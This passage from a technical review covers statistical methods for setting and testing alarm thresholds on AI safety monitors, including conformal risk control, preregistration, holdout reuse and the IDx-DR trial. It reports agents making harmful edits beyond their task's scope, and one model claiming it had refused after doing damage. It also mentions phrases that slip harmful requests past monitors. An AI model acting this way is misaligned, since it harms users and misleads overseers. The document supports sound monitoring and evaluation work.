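| 95% assurance | P(Bin(1,000, 1%) ≤ k) ≤ 5% | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |

Requiring this assurance lowers the detection rate. For the monitor in the normal-distribution example, lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the miss rate from 4.7% to 7.7%. Gao's results on the refusal benchmark show a similar tradeoff on real data. With 372 harmless calibration cases and a 10% cap on false alarms, a threshold without the safety margin detected 81% of the refusals but flagged 11.4% of the other test requests. With 95% assurance, the same probe detected 78% and flagged 8.7%. More calibration data shrinks the difference.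 With 10,000 harmless cases and a 1% cap, a threshold set for 95% assurance has 83 scores above it, and its true false alarm rate averages 0.84%.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, reach the same kind of guarantee with an upper confidence bound. For each threshold τ, the developer computes a bound U(τ) that the true false alarm rate has at most a probability δ of exceeding. The developer then selects the lowest τ for which U is within the cap at τ and at every higher threshold. Comparing many thresholds needs no further correction, because the true false alarm rate can only fall as the threshold rises. The true rate at the selected threshold can exceed the cap only if the bound is wrong at the one threshold where the true rate equals the cap, and the chance of that is at most δ. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction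 and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains δ as the chance of drawing a bad calibration set.

The choice of bound matters a great deal for a tight cap. With 4 false alarms in 1,000, the exact binomial bound is 0.91%, and with 5 it is 1.05%, so under a 1% cap the method leaves 4 scores above the threshold, as the umbrella algorithm does. The simplest alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the measured rate. For 1,000 cases and 95% assurance this is 3.9 percentage points, so no threshold could meet the cap. Even a threshold with no false alarms would need 14,979 calibration cases to meet it. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is sharper and leaves 3 scores above the threshold. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial bound when each case is either an error or not, as with false alarms and misses.

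The 5% risk applies to one monitor. If a developer calibrates ten monitors on the same harmless cases and picks the one that detects the most, its chance of breaking the cap could be as high as 50%. Dividing δ by ten brings that maximum back to 5%, but leaves only 2 of the 1,000 scores above each threshold.

### How many calibration cases a cap requires

The most cautious threshold that the data can support is the highest calibration score, which leaves nothing above it. With k = 0, the binomial condition becomes (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

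n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To cap the false alarm rate at 1% with 95% assurance, the developer needs at least 299 harmless cases, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1. With 298, even a threshold set at the highest score has slightly more than a 5% chance of being too low. Conformal risk control requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the cap and n is the number of cases, so a 1% cap needs at least 99 cases.

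| Cap | Minimum for conformal risk control | Minimum for 95% assurance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases than this, the methods set the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language-model agents that handle predictive maintenance. The 50 engines in each half of the calibration data were too few for a 1% cap, and the monitor never intervened. It also happened in Gao's test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of agents working in a web browser. Gao had 23 independent harmless calibration cases, too few for 95% assurance of even a 10% cap. A monitor with an infinite threshold has a false alarm rate of zero, but Gao reported that no threshold was available instead of presenting the zero as a success.

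A developer with just enough calibration cases to set a threshold usually gets a cautious one, which flags fewer harmless inputs than the budget allows. Gao's benchmark of high-stakes inputs had 69 harmless calibration cases. With a 5% budget, that was only enough to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which new harmless cases exceed about 1.4% of the time on average. This explains why the threshold meant for 5% flagged under 1% of the harmless test inputs.

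### Capping misses

To cap the miss rate, the developer applies the same methods to harmful calibration cases and counts the scores below the threshold. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this, designed for problems such as grading disease severity, where the worst error is calling a severe case mild. The formula and minimum sample sizes are unchanged, but harmful cases are usually much scarcer than harmless ones. With 100 harmful cases and a 5% cap on misses, the plain rule allows 5 misses in the calibration set, conformal risk control allows 4, and 95% assurance allows only 1.

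Medical datasets are often too small for any such guarantee. Tong, Xia and colleagues give the example of a widely used lung cancer dataset with 181 patients, 31 of whom had mesothelioma. Ensuring with 95% assurance that at most 5% of mesotheliomas are missed would take 59 mesothelioma cases for calibration alone. They developed an alternative with no minimum sample size, but it assumes that the measurements in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. A tight cap depends on the far tail of the distribution, where a small sample provides little evidence about whether that assumption holds.

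Tong, Feng and Li applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 events among 6,365 observations. The method trains the classifier on half of the events and sets the threshold on the other half. Those 30 events are too few to support a cap on the miss rate below 7.4%, even with the 90% assurance that the researchers used. They suggested capping the miss rate at 20% for analysts who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of observations without an event.

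### Monitors that score every step

False alarms accumulate over the steps of a task, so calibrating a monitor on individual steps caps the false alarm rate per step rather than the share of harmless tasks interrupted. The developer should instead record the highest score in each harmless calibration task and apply the chosen method to these maxima. A task triggers an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so capping the share of maxima above the threshold caps the share of interrupted tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* calibrates robot monitors on the highest score in each successful attempt. The rank argument still applies because the maximum of a new successful attempt is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration maxima, however the steps within an attempt depend on each other.

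This works even if an alarm stops the task, because nothing changes before the first alarm. But the calibration tasks have to resemble the real ones in length as well as content. A threshold calibrated on short tasks will raise too many false alarms on long ones. If the monitor averages or sums scores, the developer should calibrate on the highest value the running average or total reaches during each task.

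### A single threshold against sequential tests

When a monitor uses the maximum score, a high score counts the same at the first step as at the last, and how the scores developed has no effect. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether this simplicity makes the monitor perform much worse. They set a single threshold in two ways, by conformal risk control and by an upper confidence bound, and compared both with two versions of a more elaborate monitor called the e-valuator.

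The e-valuator treats monitoring as a hypothesis test that continues throughout the sequence. After every step, it estimates how many times likelier the scores so far would be in a bad sequence than in a good one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio passes a limit. In the "anytime" version the limit is 1/α, where α is the cap on the chance of ever flagging a good sequence, so a 5% cap requires the scores to be 20 times likelier in a bad sequence. If the ratio were exactly right, Ville's inequality would guarantee this cap however long the sequence ran. In practice, the e-valuator has to learn the ratio from calibration data, with a separate classifier for every step. The "PAC" version sets the limit from the highest ratio reached in each of an additional set of good sequences.

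The first experiment tested the monitors on language models solving problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model scored each step, and a solution counted as bad if its final answer was wrong. The two single-threshold monitors and the PAC e-valuator kept false alarms within their caps. The anytime e-valuator exceeded caps of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, presumably because it had estimated the ratio poorly. It also caught the most wrong solutions at low caps, but exceeding a cap gives a monitor an unfair advantage in that comparison. The PAC version and the upper confidence bound caught about the same number of wrong solutions. Conformal risk control caught more than the upper confidence bound, as expected from its looser guarantee.

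The single thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than the e-valuators. An earlier alarm matters if it can stop a harmful reply before the user has read it. However, Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the bad sequences that each monitor catches, so the averages for different monitors cover different sequences. If an e-valuator catches difficult cases that a single threshold misses, but catches them late, its average delay rises even though it did better on those cases.

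Two further datasets tested how well the monitors detected harmful replies. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, the monitors used a small word-by-word harm detector that other researchers had trained on FineHarm's training data. In Anthropic's red-teaming data, people tried over several turns to get harmful replies from a model. On this dataset, the monitors used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. All four monitors kept false alarms within their caps on both datasets.

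| Data | Most bad sequences caught | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Anytime e-valuator at low caps, but over the cap on Mistral; PAC e-valuator and upper confidence bound about equal | Single thresholds |
| FineHarm | Single thresholds, close to 100% | Single thresholds |
| Anthropic red-teaming | PAC e-valuator, with detection below 80% | Single thresholds |

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. Schirmer and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with a score that took no extra computation, the probability Mistral had assigned to the least likely word in each step. All four monitors did substantially worse, and at a false alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. The test capped false alarm rates at levels from 5% to 50%, far above the 0.1% that a service with a million conversations a day might need, so it is unclear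 how the methods would compare at such a low rate.

These experiments used the Hoeffding-Bentkus upper confidence bound, which is slightly more cautious than the exact binomial bound. The exact bound would probably have improved detection a little. Single thresholds can also cap the miss rate, which the e-valuator cannot do. When Schirmer and colleagues capped the miss rate on MATH, both methods stayed within the cap but raised many false alarms when it was low.

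### What the guarantees assume

Conformal risk control requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. High-probability control also requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from the same population as the cases the monitor will be used on. Gao points out that exchangeability alone isn't enough for this kind of control. A thousand harmless conversations from 20 users are not independent draws, so the true risk of breaking the cap may be well above 5%.

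Calibration data alone cannot show whether real traffic comes from the same population. Gao set the AgentDojo threshold using 100 harmless calibration cases, which gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the true false-alarm rate with 95% assurance. In testing, the false-alarm rate was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of a rate that high would have been 0.17%. The calibration had followed the correct procedure, so Gao concluded that the two sets of cases differed.

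The monitor must also stay fixed from the start of calibration. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) requires that the trained model not change and that the cases be exchangeable given its training data. A developer who rewrites a monitor's prompt after calibration needs to calibrate again, preferably on new cases. Bates and colleagues note that a monitor trained on a different population can still have a valid threshold, though it may detect less.

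Wrong labels in the calibration set can reduce detection even when the false alarm rate stays within its cap. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, studied calibration sets in which some cases belong to the other class. In one example, harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 2, and 15% of the cases labelled harmless are actually harmful. These mislabelled cases tend to score high, which pushes the threshold up. With a 5% cap and unlimited data, the threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.52. The true false alarm rate falls to 0.6%, but detection drops from 64% to 30%. A tight cap is sensitive to a much smaller share of wrong labels. With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% assurance of a 1% cap, only 4 scores may exceed the threshold, and four unnoticed harmful conversations could account for all of them.

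Tied scores can make a cap on false alarms hard to meet when a monitor gives coarse ratings, such as a language model that rates harm from 1 to 10. If 30 of 1,000 harmless conversations receive a 10, no threshold on the scale can keep false alarms to 1%. Flagging every 10 gives a rate of 3%, and setting the threshold above 10 flags nothing. *PrefixGuard* (2026), on early warnings that an AI agent is about to fail, reports this problem for a version of its monitor that sorts an agent's progress into a limited number of risk states. With a 10% cap on false alarms, 25 of 48 runs raised no alert on any test task, because too many successful tasks had also reached the highest-risk state. An earlier version of the analysis hid part of the problem by comparing scores at a lower numerical precision, which rounded away the tiny margin between the threshold and the tied scores. The monitor then flagged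 the tied cases, which inflated both its false-alarm rate and its detection rate in several runs.

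## Freezing the monitor and testing it again after a change

An alarm threshold keeps its error rates only while the rest of the monitor stays the same. The result of a confirmatory test also depends on how people label the cases, which cases they leave out and how they calculate the rates. If a developer makes any of these choices after seeing the held-out results, that choice can turn a fail into a pass.

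*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives enough detail to show how large these effects can be. Khurdi tested AI agents rather than monitors, giving each agent 20 office tasks in a simulated company's database. Khurdi ran every task at least eight times and counted the runs in which the agent did damage, meaning a harmful change outside the scope of the task. A test of a monitor involves most of the same choices.

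### What to freeze

Retraining a monitor changes its scores, so the weights have to stay fixed. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 3.09 produced 1,000 false alarms a day. If retraining raised every harmless score by 0.3, the same threshold would produce about 2,600. A prompted monitor can change without its developer doing anything, because the company hosting the language model may replace the version behind a general model name. The developer should record a dated model version along with the prompt and sampling settings. Khurdi also fixed the hosting company for each openly available model, since damage rates seemed to vary with the host and the model's numerical precision.

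Preprocessing is whatever happens to a case before the monitor scores it. If the software cuts off conversations after 50 turns, the monitor can't flag a harmful request in turn 60. Khurdi found a similar limit in the test software, which returned only the first 100 rows of a database query unless the query set its own limit. One of the databases had more than 10,000 rows, so comparing its contents before and after a task could have missed a lot of damage. Khurdi set a much higher limit and made the software report an error if an export reached it.

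The rule for combining step scores matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a monitor scores nine steps of a task at 0.1 and one at 0.95, and the alarm threshold is 0.8. The monitor raises an alarm if it uses the highest score, but not if it uses the average, which is 0.185.

Labelling rules determine which cases count as harmful. One of Khurdi's tasks asked the agent to reopen an incident and to advance a change request that lacked the required approval. The agent should have done the first and refused the second. Three models did damage in 20 of 80 runs, but the task's built-in checks scored 18 of those 20 as successes. The checks covered only the fields named in the task, while the agents had edited others, such as the implementation plan. Labels based on the agents' own statements could also have been wrong, because in 12 of 16 runs Llama 3.3 70B did damage and then declared that it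 had refused.

The developer also needs a rule for missing or unreadable outputs. Say a prompted monitor gives an unreadable reply on 10 of 200 harmful cases and misses 8 of the other 190. Its miss rate is 4.2% if the developer drops the unreadable replies, 4% if they count as alarms and 9% if they count as misses. If the release criterion allows a miss rate of at most 5%, the monitor fails only under the last rule. The test should treat unreadable replies the same way the live system does, so if that system lets a conversation continue after one, it counts as a miss.

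Errors had an even larger effect in Khurdi's data. On one task, 9 of Mistral Small's 16 runs ended in an error, all after the model had done damage. The damage rate is 10 in 16 (63%) if these runs are counted and 1 in 7 (14%) if they are dropped. Khurdi turned off a feature of the test software that repeated a failed run up to five times and kept only the last attempt, which could have hidden such errors.

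Exclusions and the unit of analysis can also change whether a result meets its threshold. Khurdi wanted to know how often a single run would look clean on a task where the agent sometimes does damage. The plan required this rate to exceed 50%, "pooled" over all model-task pairs with at least one damaging run. The models in the confirmatory test had five such pairs.

| Calculation | Clean-run rate | Above 50%? |
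|---|---:|---|
| Average over the five pairs | 57.5% | Yes |
| Average weighted by each pair's damaging runs | 49.4% | No |
| Average over four pairs, without the one that had too many errors | 62.5% | Yes |

Khurdi had frozen the wording without noticing that it allowed both of the first two calculations. The study uses the first as its main figure and reports that the criterion fails under the second. Khurdi kept the pair with too many errors because dropping it after seeing the results would have raised the rate. The same ambiguity arises for a monitor when some scenarios supply more cases than others. If a monitor misses 5 of 100 cases from one scenario and 5 of 10 from another, its miss rate is 9% across all cases but 27.5% as an average of the two scenarios' rates.

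The release criterion needs equally exact wording. "A miss rate below 5%" could refer to the measured rate or to an upper confidence bound. With 4 misses in 100 harmful cases, the measured rate is 4%, but the 95% upper bound is 8.9%. The criterion should also include the minimum number of cases for a valid test, as Gao's did. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes release gates with success criteria set in advance, to prevent developers from tuning thresholds once they know the outcome. The proposal has no empirical results yet.

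### Making the freeze checkable

Outsiders can't tell from a results page whether the criterion was set before the results were known. The reporting template *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether an evaluation had a publicly verifiable, time-stamped plan before its developers finished building the evaluation. The time stamp is most convincing when it comes from a third party, such as a public registry.

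A developer who wants to keep the plan private can publish its hash before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different code. If the developer releases the plan afterwards, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that it is the same file. A hash first published with the results identifies the file but doesn't show that the plan existed before the test. A tag in a code repository has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the repository can usually move tags and set the dates of changes.

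Hashes can also catch accidental edits. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a longevity-tuned language model, recorded a hash for every analysis script, and its analysis stops if a listed file has changed. Its repository is private, though, so outsiders can't check the date of the freeze.

Developers can't tune a monitor to data they have never seen, which is a reason to let someone else hold the test set. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) takes this approach in a protocol for auditing AI research agents. The evaluator keeps the private data and reveals the final scores only after a registered rule has fixed which output to score. Each audit uses part of an agreed error budget once it starts, even if it never finishes. Otherwise a developer could stop a test that was going badly, blame a technical fault and start again.

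Freezing thresholds before the test material exists gives an even stronger guarantee. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a pilot on 14 language models, after which the researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds. They then waited for new models, using the first eligible one, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test and five later ones for exploratory follow-ups. A monitor's developer could likewise commit to testing it on next month's traffic.

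The log should include failed and partial runs. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), which includes an independent reproduction of a model's published results, lists two attempts that crashed after reading calibration cases, as well as the single final evaluation. It also discloses a contradiction in its plan. One clause kept the test data closed until every choice was frozen, but another exempted the reproduction, which therefore ran before the freeze. The researchers set their standard for a successful reproduction (a difference of at most 0.02) after that run, and the paper labels it post hoc.

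Few studies follow their plans exactly, and readers can judge a departure if they know about it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), on adapting language models to the user's variety of a language, published its frozen plan along with its departures from it. The study used 287 requests instead of the planned 300, and a simpler resampling method than planned. Resampling as planned left all ten affected results above zero, with confidence intervals 0.93 to 1.02 times as wide as those from the simpler method.

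### The plan for *No Task Fails Every Time*

Khurdi used four language models to develop the test and three others to confirm the findings. Before running any of the three held-out models, Khurdi froze the tasks, software, labelling rules and calculations under a tag in the code repository. The plan forbade using a held-out model to debug any task, or reading the results before all three had finished. Khurdi later ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under the same rules, but the plan had already classed results from such frontier models as exploratory.

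A review of the first version of the plan found five loopholes, which Khurdi closed in the second version:

| Loophole | Rule in the second version |
|---|---|
| One unsuitable model could decide the claim that agents disguise damage as refusal | Two large held-out models test it, with a replacement named in advance |
| Two tasks on a single model could confirm that damage is random | The pattern has to appear on at least two held-out models |
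| The clean-run rate could rest on very few pairs | It needs at least 8 pairs to count as tested |
| Khurdi could add runs if a result looked imprecise | The two large models get 32 runs on the main task from the start |
| "No task fails every time" would be true of agents that never do damage | The claim needs at least 8 damaging runs |

Under another rule, if Khurdi fixed the test software after a held-out model had run, that model lost its held-out status and the affected part of the study had to restart on a new model. The rule is useful even when the bug is real, because people look harder for bugs after a disappointing result, and knowing the result can influence which bugs they fix.

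The held-out models did damage in 42 runs, across five model-task pairs. No pair had damage in every run, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. A single safety test can therefore easily miss the problem. On tasks where the development models sometimes did damage, a single run looked clean 80% of the time. This is the study's main figure, though Khurdi had used the same models to design the tasks. The held-out figure of 57.5% rested on five pairs instead of the required eight, so Khurdi reported it only as a description. Adding weaker models would probably have supplied the missing pairs, but Khurdi considered that gaming the rule.

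The plan also led Khurdi to withdraw the intended lead finding, that models in general claim to refuse while doing damage. Llama had this habit, but it appeared in only 1 of 16 damaging runs by the two large held-out models. Khurdi broke the plan's rule to rerun any pair with errors in more than 20% of runs, leaving two such pairs in the confirmatory results, but disclosed them.

### What a failed test permits

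When a monitor fails a confirmatory test, its developer can read the missed cases, retrain the monitor or change its threshold. Those cases then become development data, and the new version needs another confirmatory test. A technical fault such as a server outage can justify repeating a test without changing the monitor, but only if the protocol defined such faults beforehand.

New held-out data solves only part of the problem. Suppose the test gives a monitor that just falls short of the criterion a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer makes k attempts without ever improving the monitor enough, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

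1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% among them. This is called the Bonferroni correction. With five attempts, each test gets a 1% error budget. The last column below shows the sample size this requires for a test that allows no misses and aims to show a miss rate below 5%.

| Planned attempts | Chance of a false pass at 5% each | Error budget per attempt | Harmful cases per attempt |
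|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% | 72 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 90 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 104 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 117 |

Planning for ten attempts instead of one raises the number of cases per attempt from 59 to 104. The stricter test also rejects good monitors more often. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance of passing the 59-case test and a 35% chance of passing the 104-case test. The developer can divide the budget unequally, for example by giving the first attempt 3% and two later ones 1% each.

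### Reusing held-out data

If harmful cases are too scarce for a new test set each time, the developer may want to reuse the same ones, but this is risky because each result reveals something about them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages on the hidden answers. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, the measured error would fall from 50% to about 39%, while the error on new cases would stay at 50%. Ordinary tuning against held-out scores has the same effect, though usually more slowly.

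Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so a small lucky improvement reveals almost nothing. With k submissions and n test cases, the error in the best score shown grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

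They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not how much it helps. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. If several teams at one company test monitors on the same held-out data, the company should count their attempts together.

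Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a reusable holdout that can check many versions of a model. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, handles each version as follows:

1. It measures the error on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, within a tolerance that includes random noise, it returns the training figure. The developer learns only that this figure is about right.
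3. If they differ more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added, and deducts one unit from an overfitting budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any one held-out case can influence the answers, which makes it hard to fit a monitor to individual cases. To keep every answer within τ of the true value with probability 1 − β, the number of held-out cases has to grow roughly as

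[ln(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))},

where m is the number of versions and B is the overfitting budget. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, checking many more versions takes few extra cases as long as few of them overfit.

However, the held-out set must be very large to start with. For ten versions, an accuracy of 5 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the published constants give about 4 million cases. If the developer had fixed all ten versions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1,200. The Ladder needs fewer than 4 million, but with a 5-point margin it still takes about 30,000 cases to keep the error within 10 points over ten submissions. These are worst-case guarantees, and both methods may work with less data in practice. To measure a miss rate, though, all these cases would have to be harmful.

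Pass-or-fail feedback requires far less held-out data. Suppose a developer plans five attempts on one held-out set, learns only whether each monitor passed, and stops at the first pass. The developer reaches the third attempt only after failing twice, so they could in principle have decided beforehand which monitor to submit third. The same is true of every attempt, so the held-out data can influence when the sequence stops but not which monitors are in it. If each test has at most a 1% chance of a false pass, the total chance of one is at most 5%, as with new data. This no longer holds if the developer learns the miss rate or sees a missed case.

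| Method | What the developer learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New data for each attempt, with a divided budget | Everything about earlier tests | New harmful cases every time |
| Same data, pass or fail only, with a divided budget | One result per attempt | No information about what went wrong |
| Ladder | The score, if it clearly improves | Tens of thousands of cases for a useful guarantee |
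| Thresholdout | Approximate error rates | Possibly millions of cases for its guarantee |

Most monitor developers will have to choose between new data and pass-or-fail feedback. New data is worth the expense when they need to read the cases the monitor missed in order to repair it. If they already have several candidate repairs from development data, pass-or-fail feedback may be enough.

### Approving successive versions

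A developer who keeps updating a monitor after release also keeps testing it after the first pass, and each result affects which version they submit next. Over T tests, the developer could submit any of 2^T − 1 different versions, or 32,767 for 15 tests. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them would leave 0.0003% for each.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for a less wasteful correction for medical algorithms. Their methods also report only approval or rejection, but they pass an approved version's share of the error budget on to later tests. They can do this because the budget limits the chance of making any false approval in the sequence. A correct approval uses none of that budget, and once a false approval has occurred, later ones don't count as additional errors.

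In one set of simulations, the original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tested 50 versions on the same 100 cases, using a 10% error level each time and not correcting for repeated testing. The tests approved at least one inferior version in 75% of the simulations. By the end, they implied that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the methods that corrected for repeated testing kept the chance of a bad approval to 10%.

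A second simulation measured how many good updates the corrections would block. Over 15 tests on 800 cases, the standard Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, and recycling the budget raised this to 4.5. Accounting for the similarity between successive versions raised it to 5. The best method approved 5.5, but it required the developer to specify a hypothetical series of updates in advance. The last approved model had an average AUROC of 0.80 with this method and 0.75 with Bonferroni.

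Comparing each new version only with the last approved one can let performance decline gradually. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated such a rule, which tolerated a drop of up to 5 points in sensitivity or specificity. Each version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Every step could look acceptable, but after 20 approvals both measures would be 12.5 points lower. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Requiring each version to be acceptable against all earlier approved versions controlled it, and a fixed release criterion would also limit how far performance could fall. The error guarantees assume a stable population, a limitation that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary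 settings* (2020) also points out.

### Repairs that cannot wait

Strict freezing can delay urgent repairs. Suppose users discover a phrase that gets harmful requests past a monitor, and the developer can fix this within an hour. If the fix has to wait for a new set of harmful test cases, which might take weeks to build, the monitor will keep missing those requests. Even without an emergency, repeated testing costs money and delays improvements. Feng, Emerson and Simon make a similar complaint about locked medical algorithms, which cannot learn from data collected after approval.

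The developer can still deploy the repair immediately, as long as nobody presents the old test result as evidence about the new version. Results on familiar cases are useful exploratory evidence, and the developer can report them as such until a confirmatory test is ready. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly divides a dataset into one part that researchers can explore freely and another kept to confirm what they find.

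Some repairs also preserve part of the earlier result. The developer can leave the frozen monitor running, add a second one for the new phrase, and count an alarm from either as an alarm. The pair still flags every case the first monitor flagged, so the combined miss rate can't be higher than before on the same kind of cases. Only the false alarm rate needs a new test before release, and harmless cases for that are easy to find. Retraining the original monitor could raise the miss rate, because the new version may miss cases that the old one caught.

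## Cut-offs in clinical prediction and diagnostic trials

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The FDA based its decision partly on a trial that tested a frozen system against criteria stated in advance, so the trial closely resembles a release test for an AI monitor. Some statisticians who study clinical prediction would leave the cut-off out of the model, because the best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does in a particular setting.

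### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before photographed their eyes after four hours of training. The system returned one of three results: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality. A certified photographer then used another camera to take stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these images by majority vote, and their grades served as the correct answers.

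IDx made the system and paid for the trial. It hired a separate firm, CCR, to lock the system before enrolment, hold the images and results in escrow, and keep IDx from accessing them until the database closed. CCR also did the maintenance, since a repair by IDx would have given the company access to the system. The expert readers, clinic staff, statisticians and IDx employees could not see the system's results during the trial, and nobody ran an interim analysis. These arrangements go further than publishing a hash of the plan, which can't show that the developer stayed away from the results.

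The published protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, lists sensitivity and specificity as the endpoints and leaves their analysis to a separate statistical plan. That plan provided for the possibility that too few participants would have retinopathy. Partway through, the trial began to seek out people with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have it. The statistician triggered this step without seeing the system's results or the experts' grades. People without retinopathy who were recruited this way might be harder to classify than other people without it, so the plan included a correction to specificity.

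Of the 900 participants, 819 had usable results from both the system and the experts.

| | Correct results | Measured rate | Rate from the planned analysis | 95% confidence interval | Stated target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |

The system missed 25 people with the disease, but few of them had a severe form. According to the photographs, 38 participants had sight-threatening retinopathy, and the system detected 37 of them. A single miss rate counts mild and severe cases equally. A developer who considers some harms much worse than others could set a separate release criterion for those harms, if there are enough cases to test it.

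### Measured rates and confidence bounds

The system passed even though the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, below the 85% target, because the trial only had to rule out the null hypothesis that true sensitivity was below 75%. For specificity, the limit was 77.5%. Each test was one-sided with a 2.5% error rate, so a system passed if the lower end of its 95% interval was above the limit. The paper's abstract reports that sensitivity exceeded 85%, which is true of the measured rate. The alternative hypotheses were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, based on regulatory requirements and expected enrolment. The planners used these figures to calculate that the trial needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it.

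"Sensitivity of 85%" can therefore describe either a point-estimate criterion, which requires the measured rate to reach 85%, or a confidence-bound criterion, which requires the lower confidence bound on the true rate to exceed some limit. For 198 diseased participants, the exact binomial distribution gives the following comparison.

| Criterion | Cases the system must detect | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 75% | If it is 80% | If it is 85% |
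|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lower bound above 75% | 161 of 198 | 2% | 36% | 94% |
| Measured rate of at least 85% | 169 of 198 | under 0.1% | 3% | 49% |
| Lower bound above 85% | 179 of 198 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |

IDx-DR detected 173, enough to meet the first two criteria but not the third. The trial gives good evidence that true sensitivity was above 75%, and the interval supports a lower bound of about 82%. The evidence that sensitivity was above 85% is weaker.

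In this trial the point-estimate criterion would have been harder to meet than the confidence-bound criterion, but only because its figure was 10 points higher and the sample was fairly large. With 20 diseased participants, a system would reach a measured sensitivity of 85% by detecting 17, and a system with a true sensitivity of 75% would do so 23% of the time. To put the lower bound above 75%, a system would have to detect 19 of the 20. A smaller sample raises the measured sensitivity needed to meet a confidence-bound criterion, but leaves a point-estimate criterion unchanged and easier to pass by luck. A system whose true sensitivity exactly equals the required figure will also fail a point-estimate criterion about half the time, however many cases the developer collects.

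### Why both endpoints have to pass

A system that refers every patient has a sensitivity of 100%, and one that refers nobody has a specificity of 100%. If a trial required only high sensitivity or only high specificity, a developer could pass it by moving the cut-off. The IDx-DR trial counted as a success only if the data ruled out the null hypotheses for both sensitivity and specificity.

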